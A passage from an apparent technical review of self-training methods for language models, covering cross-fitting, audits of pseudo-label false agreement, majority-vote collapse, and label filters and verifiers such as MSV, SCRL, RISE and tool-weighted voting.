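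Zrnic and Candès used cross-prediction to estimate how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015, combining satellite images with as few as 319 parcels of land with known outcomes. Its confidence intervals were narrower than those based on the known outcomes alone, and narrower than those from a related method that uses some of the labels for training and the rest for the correction. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) places cross-prediction in a family of methods that all require some true labels. A loop that trains only on pseudo-labels can split its data into folds in the same way, but it cannot make the correction because it has no true labels.

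Confident learning uses held-out predictions to find wrong labels in an existing data set. In the count above, the solvers' answers differ from 275 labels, of which only 95 are wrong, so deleting every such label would mostly remove correct ones. Confident learning therefore also uses the predicted probabilities. For each class, it averages the held-out probability of that class over the examples labelled with it. An example becomes a suspected error if its probability for a different class reaches that class's average. The method then removes or reviews the suspected errors. Copies of a wrong label in several folds can hide it here too, because the held-out model learns the same mistake from them.

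Co-teaching trains two neural networks at the same time. In each small batch, each network selects the examples whose labels it fits best, and the other network trains on that selection. The method relies on networks learning general patterns before they memorise wrong labels, and on the two networks making different errors. It withholds no data from either network in advance, so their errors are not guaranteed to stay different.

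Double Q-learning addresses a similar problem in choosing actions. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the value of each action and uses the highest estimate as the value of the best action. When the estimates are noisy, this value tends to be too high. If ten actions are all worth exactly 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.5. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates updated from different experiences, and uses one to choose the action and the other to estimate that action's value. If the two sets have independent errors, the estimated value of the chosen action averages 0 in this example.

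### Folds by prompt in Lightning OPD 2.0

*Lightning OPD 2.0* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) applies cross-fitting to a teacher's feedback on a language model. In on-policy distillation, a model learns from its own responses while a stronger teacher model rates each token (a word or word fragment). The training signal is the difference between the log probabilities that the teacher and the original model assign to the token. Wu, Han and Cai argue that part of this difference reflects style. A teacher may give a low rating to a certain connecting word or layout even when the reasoning is correct.

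Their method estimates the stylistic part from other responses:

1. It stores the original model's responses and both models' probabilities, and divides the responses into folds. All responses to the same prompt go into one fold.
2. For each fold, it uses the other folds to calculate the average difference for each token. It also calculates averages by position in the response and by how unexpected the token was to the original model.
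3. It takes the mean of the two relevant averages and subtracts it from the token's own difference. The remainder is the training signal.

Suppose the difference for a token is −1.2 and the two averages are −0.9 and −0.5. The method subtracts their mean, −0.7, and trains on the remainder, −0.5. Without folds, the average for a rare token would consist largely of the difference being corrected, so the subtraction would remove part of the teacher's signal.

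The method outperformed the earlier version, which uses the raw differences, by 3.1 and 1.0 percentage points in average mathematics scores for two starting models and by 1.4 points in coding scores for both. These gains reflect the whole correction, and the folds are only one part of it. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that exclusion does not prove the predictable part of the difference is style.

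### What a self-training loop lacks

Chen and colleagues write that their CrossFit method uses the exclusion principle from statistics but lacks its guarantees. They have not shown that their loop has an orthogonal score or independent samples.

The missing orthogonal score matters because a solver trained on half of the documents may be weaker than one trained on all of them. If its chance of matching a correct label falls from 80% to 70%, Dr. Zero's expected difficulty reward for that question rises from 0.25 to 0.37, so the proposer receives more credit for the same question. An orthogonal score would nearly cancel small errors of this kind, but the reward formula has no term that does so.

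Independence fails for several reasons besides overlapping documents and shared pretraining. One proposer writes the questions for both folds, so if it tends to misread a certain type of sentence, it can introduce similar errors into both. A solver could learn this misreading from its own documents and repeat it on documents it has never seen. Splitting by document blocks the specific wrong answer, such as Auckland for Massey, but not necessarily the tendency to misread that type of sentence.

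The proposer also changes the distribution of the data. The theorem of Chernozhukov and colleagues applies to samples from a fixed distribution, and Lightning OPD 2.0 calculates its corrections from stored responses before training begins. In a proposer-solver loop, the held-out scores determine which questions the proposer writes next. If the 5 shared errors in the count are rewarded, similar errors can become more common in the next round, and the 5% rate at which held-out solvers repeat wrong labels may rise. Only an outside check of later rounds can show whether that rate has risen.

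## Audits: label correctness as training continues

An audit compares the labels and responses from a training run with correct answers that the run never used. The results do not feed back into training, so they show how the loop behaves without intervention. Mathematics problems are easy to audit because people have already written the answers, and researchers only need to withhold them from the model. When a proposer writes the questions, they come without correct answers, so the auditor has to construct the answers afterwards.

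### Right rewards from wrong labels

Pan and colleagues audited TTRL on Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the model trained on MATH competition problems. They tracked label accuracy, the share of questions on which the majority vote is correct, and reward accuracy, the share of responses that get the same reward they would if the true answer were the label. Label accuracy stayed around 70%, while reward accuracy fell from near 95% to about 80%.

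The "lucky hit" effect explains how 95% of rewards can be right when 30% of labels are wrong. The only wrong rewards go to responses that repeat a wrong label and to correct responses that differ from one, so

reward accuracy = 1 − false-agreement mass − lost credit.

False agreement and lost credit thus rose from about 5% of all responses at the start to about 20% by the end. They occur only on the 30% of questions with wrong labels, so the share of responses to those questions that received the wrong reward rose from about one in six to two in three. For example, 12% of the responses to a question might match the wrong label at first, while 5% give the correct answer and the rest give various other wrong answers. If training raises the label's share to 62% and the correct answer keeps its 5%, wrong rewards rise from 17% to 67% of the responses. The label has not changed, so label accuracy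 alone would not reveal this increase.

Reward accuracy also makes wrong labels look less harmful than they are, because it counts all responses equally, whereas GRPO weights them by advantage. Suppose that 4 of 32 responses match a wrong label and the other 28 are wrong in different ways. Then 28 of the 32 rewards are correct, but the update directly favours only the wrong answer given by the label, because the four matching responses each get an advantage of about +2.6 and the others get about −0.4.

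Training still raised the model's accuracy from 53.5% to 65.1% on MATH-500 and from 24.6% to 31.1% on problems from the AMC competitions. A model can therefore improve while its rewards get less accurate, at least for a time.

### Collapse onto one answer

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which the same starting model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996. The run used a majority-vote reward like TTRL's, taken from *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025). The maximum reward was apparently 2, with one point for matching the vote and one for putting the answer in the required format. The model trained on 7,500 MATH problems, with eight responses to each.

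Over the last 50 training steps, nearly every response gave the final answer 1. This is the correct answer to about 2.4% of the problems, which accounts for the remaining accuracy. Agreement was close to 100%, label truth and solver truth were about 2%, and false-agreement mass was about 98%. Almost no credit was lost, because hardly any response differed from the label. Hardly any lucky hits remained either, so reward accuracy was also about 2%.

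The model may still have been able to solve the problems. In one response from majority-vote training, it had to find the sum of the positions of a graph's two vertical asymptotes. It worked through the algebra correctly and arrived at −5/3, but then gave 1 as its final answer.

Each question has its own vote, but all questions share one set of parameters, so a single answer can spread from one question to others. Ye and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which each possible answer has a bias term that applies to every question. If the answer 1 wins slightly more votes than the others in one batch, the update raises its bias. That answer then becomes more likely on every question and wins more votes in the next batch. When all responses to a question agree, every advantage is zero, so a fully collapsed model receives no signal that could change it.

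Measurements of token probabilities support this account. The probabilities of the final-answer tokens moved far from the original model's, while those of the preceding reasoning tokens changed much more slowly. Ye and colleagues therefore designed OM-GRPO, which calculates rewards from the final answers but excludes the answer tokens from the update. Training can then change an answer only through the reasoning that leads to it. The method also rewards each answer in proportion to its frequency and improves the frequency estimates by having the model compare pairs of its own responses.

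With OM-GRPO, the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.2% across nine benchmarks, compared with 32.6% for majority voting and 35.6% for training on true answers. Training collapsed again when the answer tokens were no longer excluded from the update. It remained stable with those tokens at a quarter of their normal weight, deteriorated slowly at half and collapsed quickly at three quarters. However, excluding the answer tokens does not correct a wrong vote, and the update still favours the reasoning that produced the winning answer.

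Some majority-vote runs do not collapse. Pan and colleagues' TTRL run started from the same model and did not collapse, but it used more responses per vote, a lower learning rate and fewer passes through the data, so it is unclear which difference mattered. A stronger starting model also helps. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base by majority vote, its validation accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%, losing all of the gains, but the model did not end up repeating a single answer.

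Wang and colleagues report a collapse in a model that could solve almost none of its problems at the start, whereas the model in the run that converged on 1 could initially solve many. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct averaged 0.8% on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. During the run, the accuracy of its pseudo-labels stayed close to zero, while the average share of responses that gave the most common answer approached 100%. Test accuracy eventually fell to zero. Almost all the votes were wrong from the start, so training made the model consistent without ever giving it a useful signal. Wang and colleagues do not name the training method behind this run, but all four methods they tried collapsed with this model and benchmark.

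### The loss of rare correct answers

Training can also remove correct answers without lowering average accuracy. A model that usually gets a question wrong may still answer it correctly now and then, and majority voting treats those responses as failures. Ye and colleagues measured both the average accuracy and the share of questions that at least one of several responses answers correctly. They trained each model by majority vote on the test questions, without the answers, and then tested it on the same questions. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

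| Questions | Responses per question | Average accuracy, before and after | Solved at least once, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16 | 4.4% → 15.6% | 30.0% → 20.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 16 | 1.7% → 6.3% | 20.0% → 10.0% |
| AMC | 8 | 22.4% → 40.7% | 63.9% → 55.4% |
| MATH-500 | 4 | 49.2% → 78.4% | 76.2% → 81.2% |
| GSM8K | 4 | 71.0% → 93.7% | 93.8% → 94.3% |

On the three competition sets, the model's average accuracy rose, but the number of problems it solved at least once fell. On AIME 2024, for instance, that number fell from nine of 30 to six. On MATH-500 and on GSM8K, which contains school word problems, both measures rose. For the two other models that Ye and colleagues tested, the number of problems solved at least once also fell on all three competition sets and rose on GSM8K.

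Voting theory predicts this pattern if the correct answer is usually the most common one on easy questions and more often in the minority on hard ones. The scores do not show whether a wrong vote caused each loss, but one case is hard to explain otherwise. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved seven of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once in 16 attempts. Afterwards it solved two of the 30 on every attempt and never solved the other 28. Its average accuracy barely changed, from 6.9% to 6.7%. Voting cannot select a correct answer that no longer appears among the responses, and such an answer can return only through what the model learns from other questions.

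Some of the narrowing may come from reinforcement learning in general. In a separate experiment, the same Llama model trained on MATH problems and then attempted the AMC set. The share of AMC problems it solved at least once fell from 49.4% to 43.4% when it trained with true answers, and to 39.8% with votes.

### Improvement despite wrong rewards

A model can sometimes improve despite wrong rewards. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 24.0% on Ye and colleagues' nine benchmarks before training. Majority voting raised the average to 32.6%, achieving about three quarters of the gain from training on true answers, though the same method later reduced the model to a single answer. The 32.6% comes from the best checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the collapse, which Ye and colleagues chose using validation problems with known answers. A loop without any true labels could not choose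 its stopping point in this way.

Wang and colleagues cite *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which models improve even under imperfect or spurious rewards. If models can improve with rewards that carry little or no information about correctness, a rising benchmark score is weak evidence that a loop's labels are right. Sharpening is one possible explanation for the improvement, since it relies on answers the model already contains.

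Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning the model saw the test problems during pretraining. Wang and colleagues cite *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) on this risk. Ye and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of competition problems that appeared after the model's release. It averaged 2.2% after majority-vote training and 4.2% after training with true answers. Ye and colleagues do not give the untrained model's score on these problems, so the results do not show how much either kind of training improved the model.

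### The audit of Dr. Zero

Chen and colleagues audited Dr. Zero by rerunning its loop with Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each run had three rounds, each with 18 proposer updates and 25 solver updates, for a total of 129 steps. This was fewer than in the original Dr. Zero experiments.

At every step, Chen and colleagues saved the source document, the pseudo-label and the five solver responses. After training, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked out a reference answer from the evidence in each document, then judged the label and the responses against it. If the evidence did not support a judgement, the case stayed unresolved. Chen and colleagues audited all five responses instead of their majority answer because the proposer's reward depends on how many of the five match the label.

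False-agreement mass rose from an average of 0.4% in the first round to 6.1% in the third for the 4B model, and from 0.3% to 8.8% for the 9B model. Lost credit fell over the same period. At first, a wrong label was more likely to cause a correct response to go unrewarded than to match a response with the same error. By the end, a match was more likely.

The published averages for the third round make it possible to reconstruct how labels and responses combined. There are five possible cases:

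| Pseudo-label | Response | Share of pairs, 4B | Share of pairs, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 64.9% | 66.4% |
| Correct | Wrong | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer (false agreement) | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| Wrong | Correct (lost credit) | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 17.2% | 15.0% |

Chen and colleagues report the shares for false agreement and lost credit directly. The other three shares follow from the agreement rates (71.0% and 75.2%) and label correctness rates (74.7% and 73.7%) they also report.

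Agreement consists of the pairs in which both answers are correct plus the false agreement. Solver truth consists of the pairs in which both are correct plus the lost credit. Therefore

solver truth = agreement − false-agreement mass + lost credit.

For the 4B model this gives 71.0 − 6.1 + 2.0 = 66.9%, and for the 9B model 75.2 − 8.8 + 2.5 = 68.9%. Both results equal the solver truth that Chen and colleagues report. Their figures are therefore consistent with each other, but the auditor may still have judged incorrectly, because the equation would also hold if it consistently used wrong reference answers.

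Agreement overstates how often the solver is right exactly when false agreement exceeds lost credit. In the first round, lost credit was larger, so agreement slightly understated how often the solver was right. In the third round, agreement was too high by 4.1 percentage points for the 4B model and 6.3 for the 9B model. This change could not have been detected from agreement alone.

The table also shows how often the solver repeated a wrong label. About 25% of the 4B model's labels were wrong, and the solver matched 24% of those, or 6.1% of all labels. For the 9B model, the solver matched 33% of the wrong labels. Dr. Zero's difficulty reward is highest when the solver matches a label about one third of the time. If every wrong label had the average match rate, its expected reward would be 0.63 for the 4B model and 0.67, the maximum, for the 9B model. Correct labels, which the solvers matched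 87% and 90% of the time, would earn only 0.16 and 0.12. The real difference may be smaller, because match rates can vary between labels. If a solver always repeats some wrong labels and never repeats the others, none of those labels earns the proposer a difficulty reward.

Both models nevertheless scored slightly higher on seven search benchmarks after each round, so no one could have detected the growth in false agreement from these scores. Over the whole run, the average rose from 38.4% to 40.0% for the 4B model and from 40.9% to 42.8% for the 9B model.

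### How far to trust the Dr. Zero figures

About 14% of the third-round pairs remained unresolved. If the published rates are shares of the resolved pairs, the 4B model's false agreement is 5.2% of all pairs, and the unresolved pairs could raise it to as much as 19.3%. For the 9B model, the range is 7.6% to 21.7%. The unresolved pairs are probably not a random sample and could include a good deal of false agreement, since a question that its document does not support is also more likely to have a wrong label. However, the measured rise would disappear only if the first round's unresolved pairs contained much more false agreement than the third round's.

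The auditor can also make mistakes. If it wrongly rejects an answer on which label and response agree, the pair counts as false agreement. In the first round, the auditor found false agreement in only 0.4% of the 4B model's pairs, so it can have made this mistake in at most 0.4% of them. A constant error rate therefore cannot explain the 6.1% in the third round, but an error rate that grew as the questions became harder could explain part of it. The auditor may also misread a document in the same way as the proposer and solver, and the true figure would then be higher. If the document itself is wrong, the reference answer will probably be wrong too.

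Chen and colleagues argue that it would be impractical for people to check every step, because each check can involve a long chain of evidence from specialised documents. People could roughly estimate the auditor's error rate by checking a few hundred randomly chosen pairs, but Chen and colleagues report no such check. The averages for each round also come from the steps of a single run per model, so they do not show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

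Even a perfect auditor could not establish why false agreement grew. Chen and colleagues point out that harder questions may lower correctness but do not by themselves explain why label and response increasingly share the same wrong answer. The solver may be learning errors from its labels, but false agreement could rise even if the solver never changed. The proposer's reward also favours wrong labels that the solver sometimes matches, so over several rounds the proposer could move towards documents that both models already misread at the start. Chen and colleagues describe false agreement as a diagnostic, not as causal proof. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that gives the same questions and labels to solvers with different training histories.

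## Training comparisons: filtering labels by repeated sampling

A training comparison, unlike an audit, changes one part of the self-training loop, repeats the training and compares the result with an unchanged run. The most direct change is to add a filter that keeps wrong labels out of the training data. Most such filters sample several answers to the same question from a model and measure how much the answers agree.

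### Three answers with the document and three without

Chen and colleagues added such a filter, multi-sample verification (MSV), to Dr. Zero. It checks every question the proposer writes:

1. The model being trained answers the question three times with the source document and three times without it. The prompts leave out the proposer's own answer.
2. Within each group of three, an answer is the majority if at least two of the three agree on it.
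3. The question enters training only if both groups have a majority and the two majorities match.
4. The matching answer replaces the proposer's answer as the pseudo-label.

The answers given with the document test whether the source supports the label, and those given without it test whether the answer is stable. If the proposer wrongly says Auckland awarded Holmes à Court's degree, the label changes to Massey as long as the model reads the biography correctly at least twice in each group.

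A short calculation shows what the filter lets through. If each sample independently gives a certain answer with probability p, that answer wins one group with probability 3p² − 2p³ and both groups with probability

(3p² − 2p³)².

A correct answer that the model gives 90% of the time passes with probability 0.94. A systematic error that it gives 60% of the time in both groups passes with probability 0.42. If the other 40% of its answers are correct, the correct answer passes with probability 0.12, and MSV rejects the question in the remaining 46% of cases. About 77% of the labels MSV admits for such questions are therefore wrong, compared with 60% when each label is a single sampled answer.

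MSV can still improve the labels on a mixed set of questions. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on 80 questions and makes the 60% error on the other 20. If we took a single answer per question, 20% of the labels would be wrong. MSV would admit about 86 of the 100 questions, and about 10% of their labels would be wrong.

The filter works best when an error appears in only one group. If the model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time with the document but 10% of the time without it, the error passes the filter with probability 0.02. However, a search agent can look up the answer when the document is missing from its prompt, and it may then find the same biography and misread the same sentence.

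### What MSV changed in Dr. Zero

Chen and colleagues reran the three rounds of training with MSV for both model sizes. The third-round audit gave these averages:

| Measure | 4B, Dr. Zero | 4B, MSV | 9B, Dr. Zero | 9B, MSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label truth | 74.7% | 74.7% | 73.7% | 77.0% |
| Solver truth | 66.9% | 70.8% | 68.9% | 72.7% |
| Agreement | 71.0% | 74.5% | 75.2% | 78.8% |
| False-agreement mass | 6.1% | 5.7% | 8.8% | 7.2% |
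| Lost credit | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 1.1% |

False agreement fell for both model sizes, but agreement still overstated the solver's accuracy by almost as much as before. The gap was 3.7 percentage points instead of 4.1 for the 4B model, and 6.1 instead of 6.3 for the 9B model.

The 4B model's label truth did not change, which is surprising for a filter that replaces labels. Most of the wrong labels may have been errors the model makes consistently, or the proposer may have developed differently in the two runs, so that they did not label the same questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that poor labels contribute to false agreement, but that a second cause, coupled feedback, remains. They also tested MSV together with CrossFit, which removes coupled feedback.

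Average accuracy on the seven search benchmarks rose from 40.0% to 40.7% for the 4B model and from 42.8% to 43.6% for the 9B model. This is about ten more correct answers per model on the 1,325 test questions. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance could explain these differences, although MSV was slightly ahead after every round for both models.

The improvement required about 90% more processor time. Chen and colleagues reserved eight H200 processors for each run, and MSV raised the total from 379 to 719 processor-hours for the 4B model and from 476 to 903 for the 9B model. These hours include waiting time, so the computation itself may have grown by a different amount. The models also generated more than twice as much text in one run, up from 83 million to 195 million tokens.

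### Abstention and negative labels

TTRL rewards the most common answer even when few responses support it, and GRPO amplifies such weak majorities, because each matching response has an advantage of √((1 − f)/f), where f is the share of responses that match. In *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), Yan, Liang and colleagues propose a method called SCRL that abstains in these cases. It uses two rules:

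- The most common answer becomes a positive label only if it has at least 37.5% of the responses and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points.
- An answer becomes a negative label if it has less than 12.5% of the responses and the model was at least as uncertain when producing them as it was on average for that question. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

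A response with the positive label receives a reward equal to its answer's share of the responses. A response with a negative label receives its answer's share minus 0.125, which makes the reward negative. Another small term favours less uncertain responses.

Suppose 18 of 64 responses give the same wrong answer, 15 give the correct one and the rest are scattered among other answers. TTRL rewards the 18 wrong responses. SCRL assigns no positive label, because the leading answer has only 28% of the responses, and it penalises only rare answers. But SCRL does not help against a strong shared error. In the earlier example, with 32 responses giving the same wrong answer, 16 giving the correct one and 16 scattered, the wrong answer has 50% of the responses and leads by 25 percentage points. It becomes the positive label and receives a reward of about 0.5, while the correct answer receives about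 zero.

Yan and colleagues compared SCRL with TTRL on five benchmarks. With 32 responses per question, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-3B scored 8.4% on AIME 2025 when trained with SCRL and 2.6% with TTRL. SCRL also scored 0.7 to 2.1 points higher on three other benchmarks, but it scored lower on Minerva, a set of physics-based mathematics problems (29.5% versus 31.6%). Its average gain was 1.6 points, which shrank to 0.7 with 64 responses per question, as one would expect if larger samples make the vote more stable.

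For Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 responses, SCRL outperformed TTRL by 7.7 points on average. Most of this gain came from Minerva, where SCRL reached 41.6% and TTRL reached 14.5% before its training deteriorated. On the other four benchmarks, SCRL was ahead by 2.8 points on average.

Abstention alone did not produce these gains. When Yan and colleagues removed the negative labels and kept the thresholds, the 3B model scored 1.2% on AIME 2025 and 37.7% on the AMC problems. Both scores are below TTRL's 2.6% and 39.4%, and the first is also below the untrained model's 1.9%. Removing the thresholds and keeping the negative labels gave 3.9% and 41.8%. The AMC score is slightly higher than the full method's 41.5%, so the thresholds may reject useful labels when the model is already fairly accurate. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so small differences on it are weak evidence.

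SCRL's negative labels were almost always right on the AMC problems. Rare answers are usually wrong, so accurate negative labels are easier to produce than accurate positive ones. SCRL's positive labels were more accurate than TTRL's, particularly early in training, but SCRL assigns them only to questions with a clear majority answer, and these questions are probably easier.

SCRL also preserved more of the model's rare correct answers than TTRL did. Yan and colleagues trained the 3B model on AIME 2025 alone and tested it on AMC with 16 attempts per problem. The untrained model solved 67.5% of the problems at least once, compared with 54.2% after TTRL and 60.2% after SCRL.

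### Confidence bands

Some filters reject questions when the sampled answers agree too much, as well as when they agree too little. *RISE* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses such a filter in a proposer-solver loop for vision-language models. The proposer writes a question about an image, the solver answers it ten times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. The question is kept only if that answer has between 30% and 80% of the votes. Xu and colleagues regard questions above this range as too easy to teach the solver much and those below it as too noisy.

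The upper limit does not select for correct labels. If the solver answers a question correctly 90% of the time, at least nine of ten answers will be correct with probability 0.74, so the band usually discards the question. If the solver gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the correct one 40% of the time, the band keeps the question about 95% of the time. The solver can learn more from the remaining questions, but its votes on them are less reliable. When the proposer supplies the label, an upper and a lower limit can also exclude the questions that would correct a persistent error, because a solver that always gives the wrong answer never matches a correct label.

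Xu and colleagues report no run without the band, so its separate effect is unknown. They did remove a second filter, the supervisor, which uses the current solver to judge whether each question is valid and whether the voted answer is correct. The band was not enough to keep training stable without the supervisor. The average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven benchmarks rose from 48.2% to 50.4% after 20 steps, then fell to 44.9% after 60. With the supervisor, it reached 51.7%.

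The failure is partly due to the proposer's reward, which peaks when half of the solver's answers agree. Questions that ask for a rough estimate of a quantity in a picture easily produce this much disagreement, and without the supervisor the proposer wrote more and more of them. Late in training, fewer than 10% of its questions were valid and correct. A newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, did not collapse, and about 30% of its questions were still valid and correct.

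Xu and colleagues used another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, to check the supervisor's decisions. The supervisor caught about 90% of the faulty samples, but about 30% of the samples it rejected were fine. They accept this loss because candidate questions are plentiful and training on faulty ones does more harm than discarding good ones. The supervisor's accuracy did not decline as the solver changed, which they take as evidence that the check did not degrade as the training loop ran. However, Qwen3.5-Plus belongs to the same Qwen family, so it may miss errors that the family shares.

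### Answerability checks with unrelated documents

In *Search Self-play* (2025), Lu, Wen and colleagues give the proposer an answer drawn from public training sets. The proposer searches for related facts and writes a question that should lead to that answer. The answer is therefore real, but the question may be ambiguous or have a different answer. The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, so an impossible question would earn the maximum. Search Self-play therefore depends more heavily on its filter than Dr. Zero, whose formula gives no difficulty reward to a question with no matching responses.

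The filter gives a checking model the question and everything the proposer found, but does not let it search. If the checking model fails to produce the intended answer, the filter discards the question. By default, the checking model is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is separate from the model being trained.

A question can pass this check and still be impossible to answer for a solver that has to search. For example, a proposer that found five biographies could ask who was born first, which has a clear answer among those five people but not across an entire encyclopaedia. Lu and colleagues therefore mix in documents from other questions' searches. With more people included, the intended answer is less likely to be the earliest-born, so such questions fail the check more often.

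They varied the number of unrelated documents while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Filter | Average on three general benchmarks | Average on four multi-hop benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 49.5% | 36.7% |
| Check, no unrelated documents | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| Check, 1 unrelated document | 58.5% | 36.9% |
| Check, 4 unrelated documents | 60.0% | 41.6% |
| Check, 7 unrelated documents | 57.8% | 35.9% |

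Training raised the model's average across all seven benchmarks from 41.5% to about 42.2% without the check and to 49.5% with the check and four unrelated documents, so almost all of the gain depended on the check.

Lu and colleagues chose four because it gave the best scores, and they attribute the decline at seven to confusion during checking. The evidence for exactly four is weak. One unrelated document did no better than none, and the main results come from the same benchmarks used to choose the number. The comparison measures only final accuracy, so it does not show how many faulty questions each version let through.

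In a run with the base version of the same model, the share of questions that passed the check rose from nearly zero to about 50%. Lu and colleagues interpret this increase as better question writing, and say they chose to lose some valid questions so that the ones they keep are reliable. The pass rate alone cannot show whether the questions became better or only better suited to the checker.

How training treats questions that fail a check also matters. When Lu and colleagues gave the proposer a reward of −0.1 for failed questions instead of zero, the proposer's output became more random and the supply of valid questions collapsed. The solver's reward still rose because it kept training on a small set of old questions.

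Chen and colleagues describe *SearchMaster* (2026), another self-play method for search agents, as the closest complementary diagnosis of misleading training signals in this setting.

### Repeated judgments of a finished solution

A model can also judge its own solutions instead of comparing their final answers. *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) tests this on existing mathematics, science and coding questions, without using the available answers. The model writes up to eight solutions per question and judges each in three stages. One stage checks cycle consistency, typically by reconstructing the question from the answer and comparing it with the original. The other two check factual accuracy and overall correctness. The model repeats each check up to five times, and a solution enters the training data only if every judgment is favourable.

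Under the strictest setting, a solution needs 15 favourable judgments to pass. If the judgments were independent, a wrong solution that the model approves 90% of the time would pass with probability 0.21, and one it approves half the time would almost never pass. A correct solution with a 98% approval rate would pass with probability 0.74. Repetition therefore filters out wrong solutions that the model approves only some of the time, but not those it always approves.

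Sampling more solutions also makes it more likely that a wrong one enters the training data. If all eight solutions to a question are wrong and each passes with probability 0.21, at least one enters about 84% of the time.

Qwen3-4B had its best results in mathematics with eight solutions and five repetitions, gaining 10.0 points on AIME 2026 and 6.7 on HMMT, another competition. The aggregate gain of 16.7 points in the abstract is the sum of the two. When the model wrote few solutions per question, stricter checking could leave too little training data.

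The evidence for the filter is clearest in coding, where training on unfiltered solutions lowered the model's scores on both test sets and training on filtered ones raised them. Lee and Liang also report that the three-stage check produced better training data than a simpler correctness prompt repeated the same number of times. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had smaller and less consistent gains.

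### Shared errors and easier questions

Except in Search Self-Play, the model being trained does most or all of the checking itself. Lee and Liang argue that a self-check need not be perfect, because the accepted solutions only have to be better training data than unfiltered ones. That is a reasonable standard for the single round of training they study. Over repeated rounds, the errors that pass the filter also train the model that does the next round of checking, so the filter may become less able to detect them.

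Filtering can also lower the error rate by selecting easier questions. Suppose the false-agreement mass is 2% on the easy half of the questions and 14% on the hard half, for an average of 8%. A filter that admits 90% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones lowers the average to 5.7% without correcting any labels or responses.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for reporting question difficulty, coverage and performance on fixed tests alongside false agreement. Their results suggest that it may affect MSV. Solver truth on generated questions was almost 4 points higher with MSV at both sizes, but accuracy on the fixed benchmarks was less than 1 point higher. Easier generated questions would produce this pattern, although generated and benchmark questions also differ in other ways.

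Discarding hard questions can also limit what the model learns. Yan and colleagues attribute their 3B model's lower Minerva score to this. The model lacked knowledge of physics, so its answers varied widely, and correct answers written with different precision or in different forms split the vote further. SCRL then abstained so often that the model received too few positive labels.

The filters differ greatly in how much computation they add. SCRL's thresholds and RISE's band use responses that the loop samples anyway, so they need almost no extra generation. MSV adds six answers per question, each of which may involve several searches. Self-Verified Distillation needs up to 120 judgments per question with eight solutions and five repetitions. However, it builds its data set only once, and the trained model answers test questions in a single attempt.

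## Training comparisons: verifiers that check the labels

Sampling more answers cannot reveal an error that a model makes consistently. A verifier (a program, model or model role that judges whether an answer is correct) can reveal it only by using information that the vote among those answers lacks. This information may come from a calculation, a few known correct answers, the reasoning behind the responses, or another model.

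### Votes weighted by executed code

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to weight TTRL's majority vote. For each of the 64 responses, a second language model writes a short Python program to answer the question. It may use the response as a hint but is instructed not to assume that the response is right. An interpreter runs the program, and the response counts as verified if its answer equals the program's output. A verified response gets ω votes and any other response gets one. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label, and training continues as in TTRL.

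The best results came with ω = 5. In the earlier example, 32 responses give the same wrong answer, 16 are correct and 16 are scattered among other answers. If the verifier approved every correct response and no wrong one, the correct answer would win by 80 votes to 32. The verifier in the main experiments, a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, was much less accurate. It judged about three quarters of the responses correctly, but only 25% to 39% of those it approved were right, depending on the model that wrote them. These figures imply that it approved about half of the correct responses and a fifth of the wrong ones. On average, a correct response would get 3 votes and a wrong one 1.8. The correct answer in the example would lose 48 to about 58, and it would need at least 20 responses to win.

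The verifier's judgements work better as extra votes than as a strict filter because it makes so many mistakes. Accuracy on AIME was almost as high with ω = 2 as with ω = 5, but counting only the verified responses was less reliable.

Liao and colleagues compared their method with TTRL on five models with one to four billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Questions on which verification changed the label | Average gain over TTRL |
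|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 12.9% | 1.7 points |
| AMC | 10.8% | 2.5 points |
| AIME 2024 | 5.4% | 2.8 points |

The average gain was largest on the hardest benchmark, although verification changed the fewest labels there. The percentages include every changed label, so they do not show how often a correct label replaced a wrong one. The method beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Nine of the gains were smaller than the standard deviation of TTRL's scores, so the consistent improvement across all 15 is better evidence than any single comparison.

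Across MATH-500's five difficulty levels, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 0.2 percentage points on each of the two easiest and 2.0 to 2.3 points on the three hardest. The gain in percentage points stops growing at the middle level. Liao and colleagues emphasise that the relative gain keeps growing up to the hardest level, but this is because TTRL's scores are lower there.

As in TTRL, the models trained on the test questions without their answers. The advantage also carried over to other questions. After training on AIME alone, the same model scored 68.0% on MATH-500 if the training used verification and 65.5% if it didn't.

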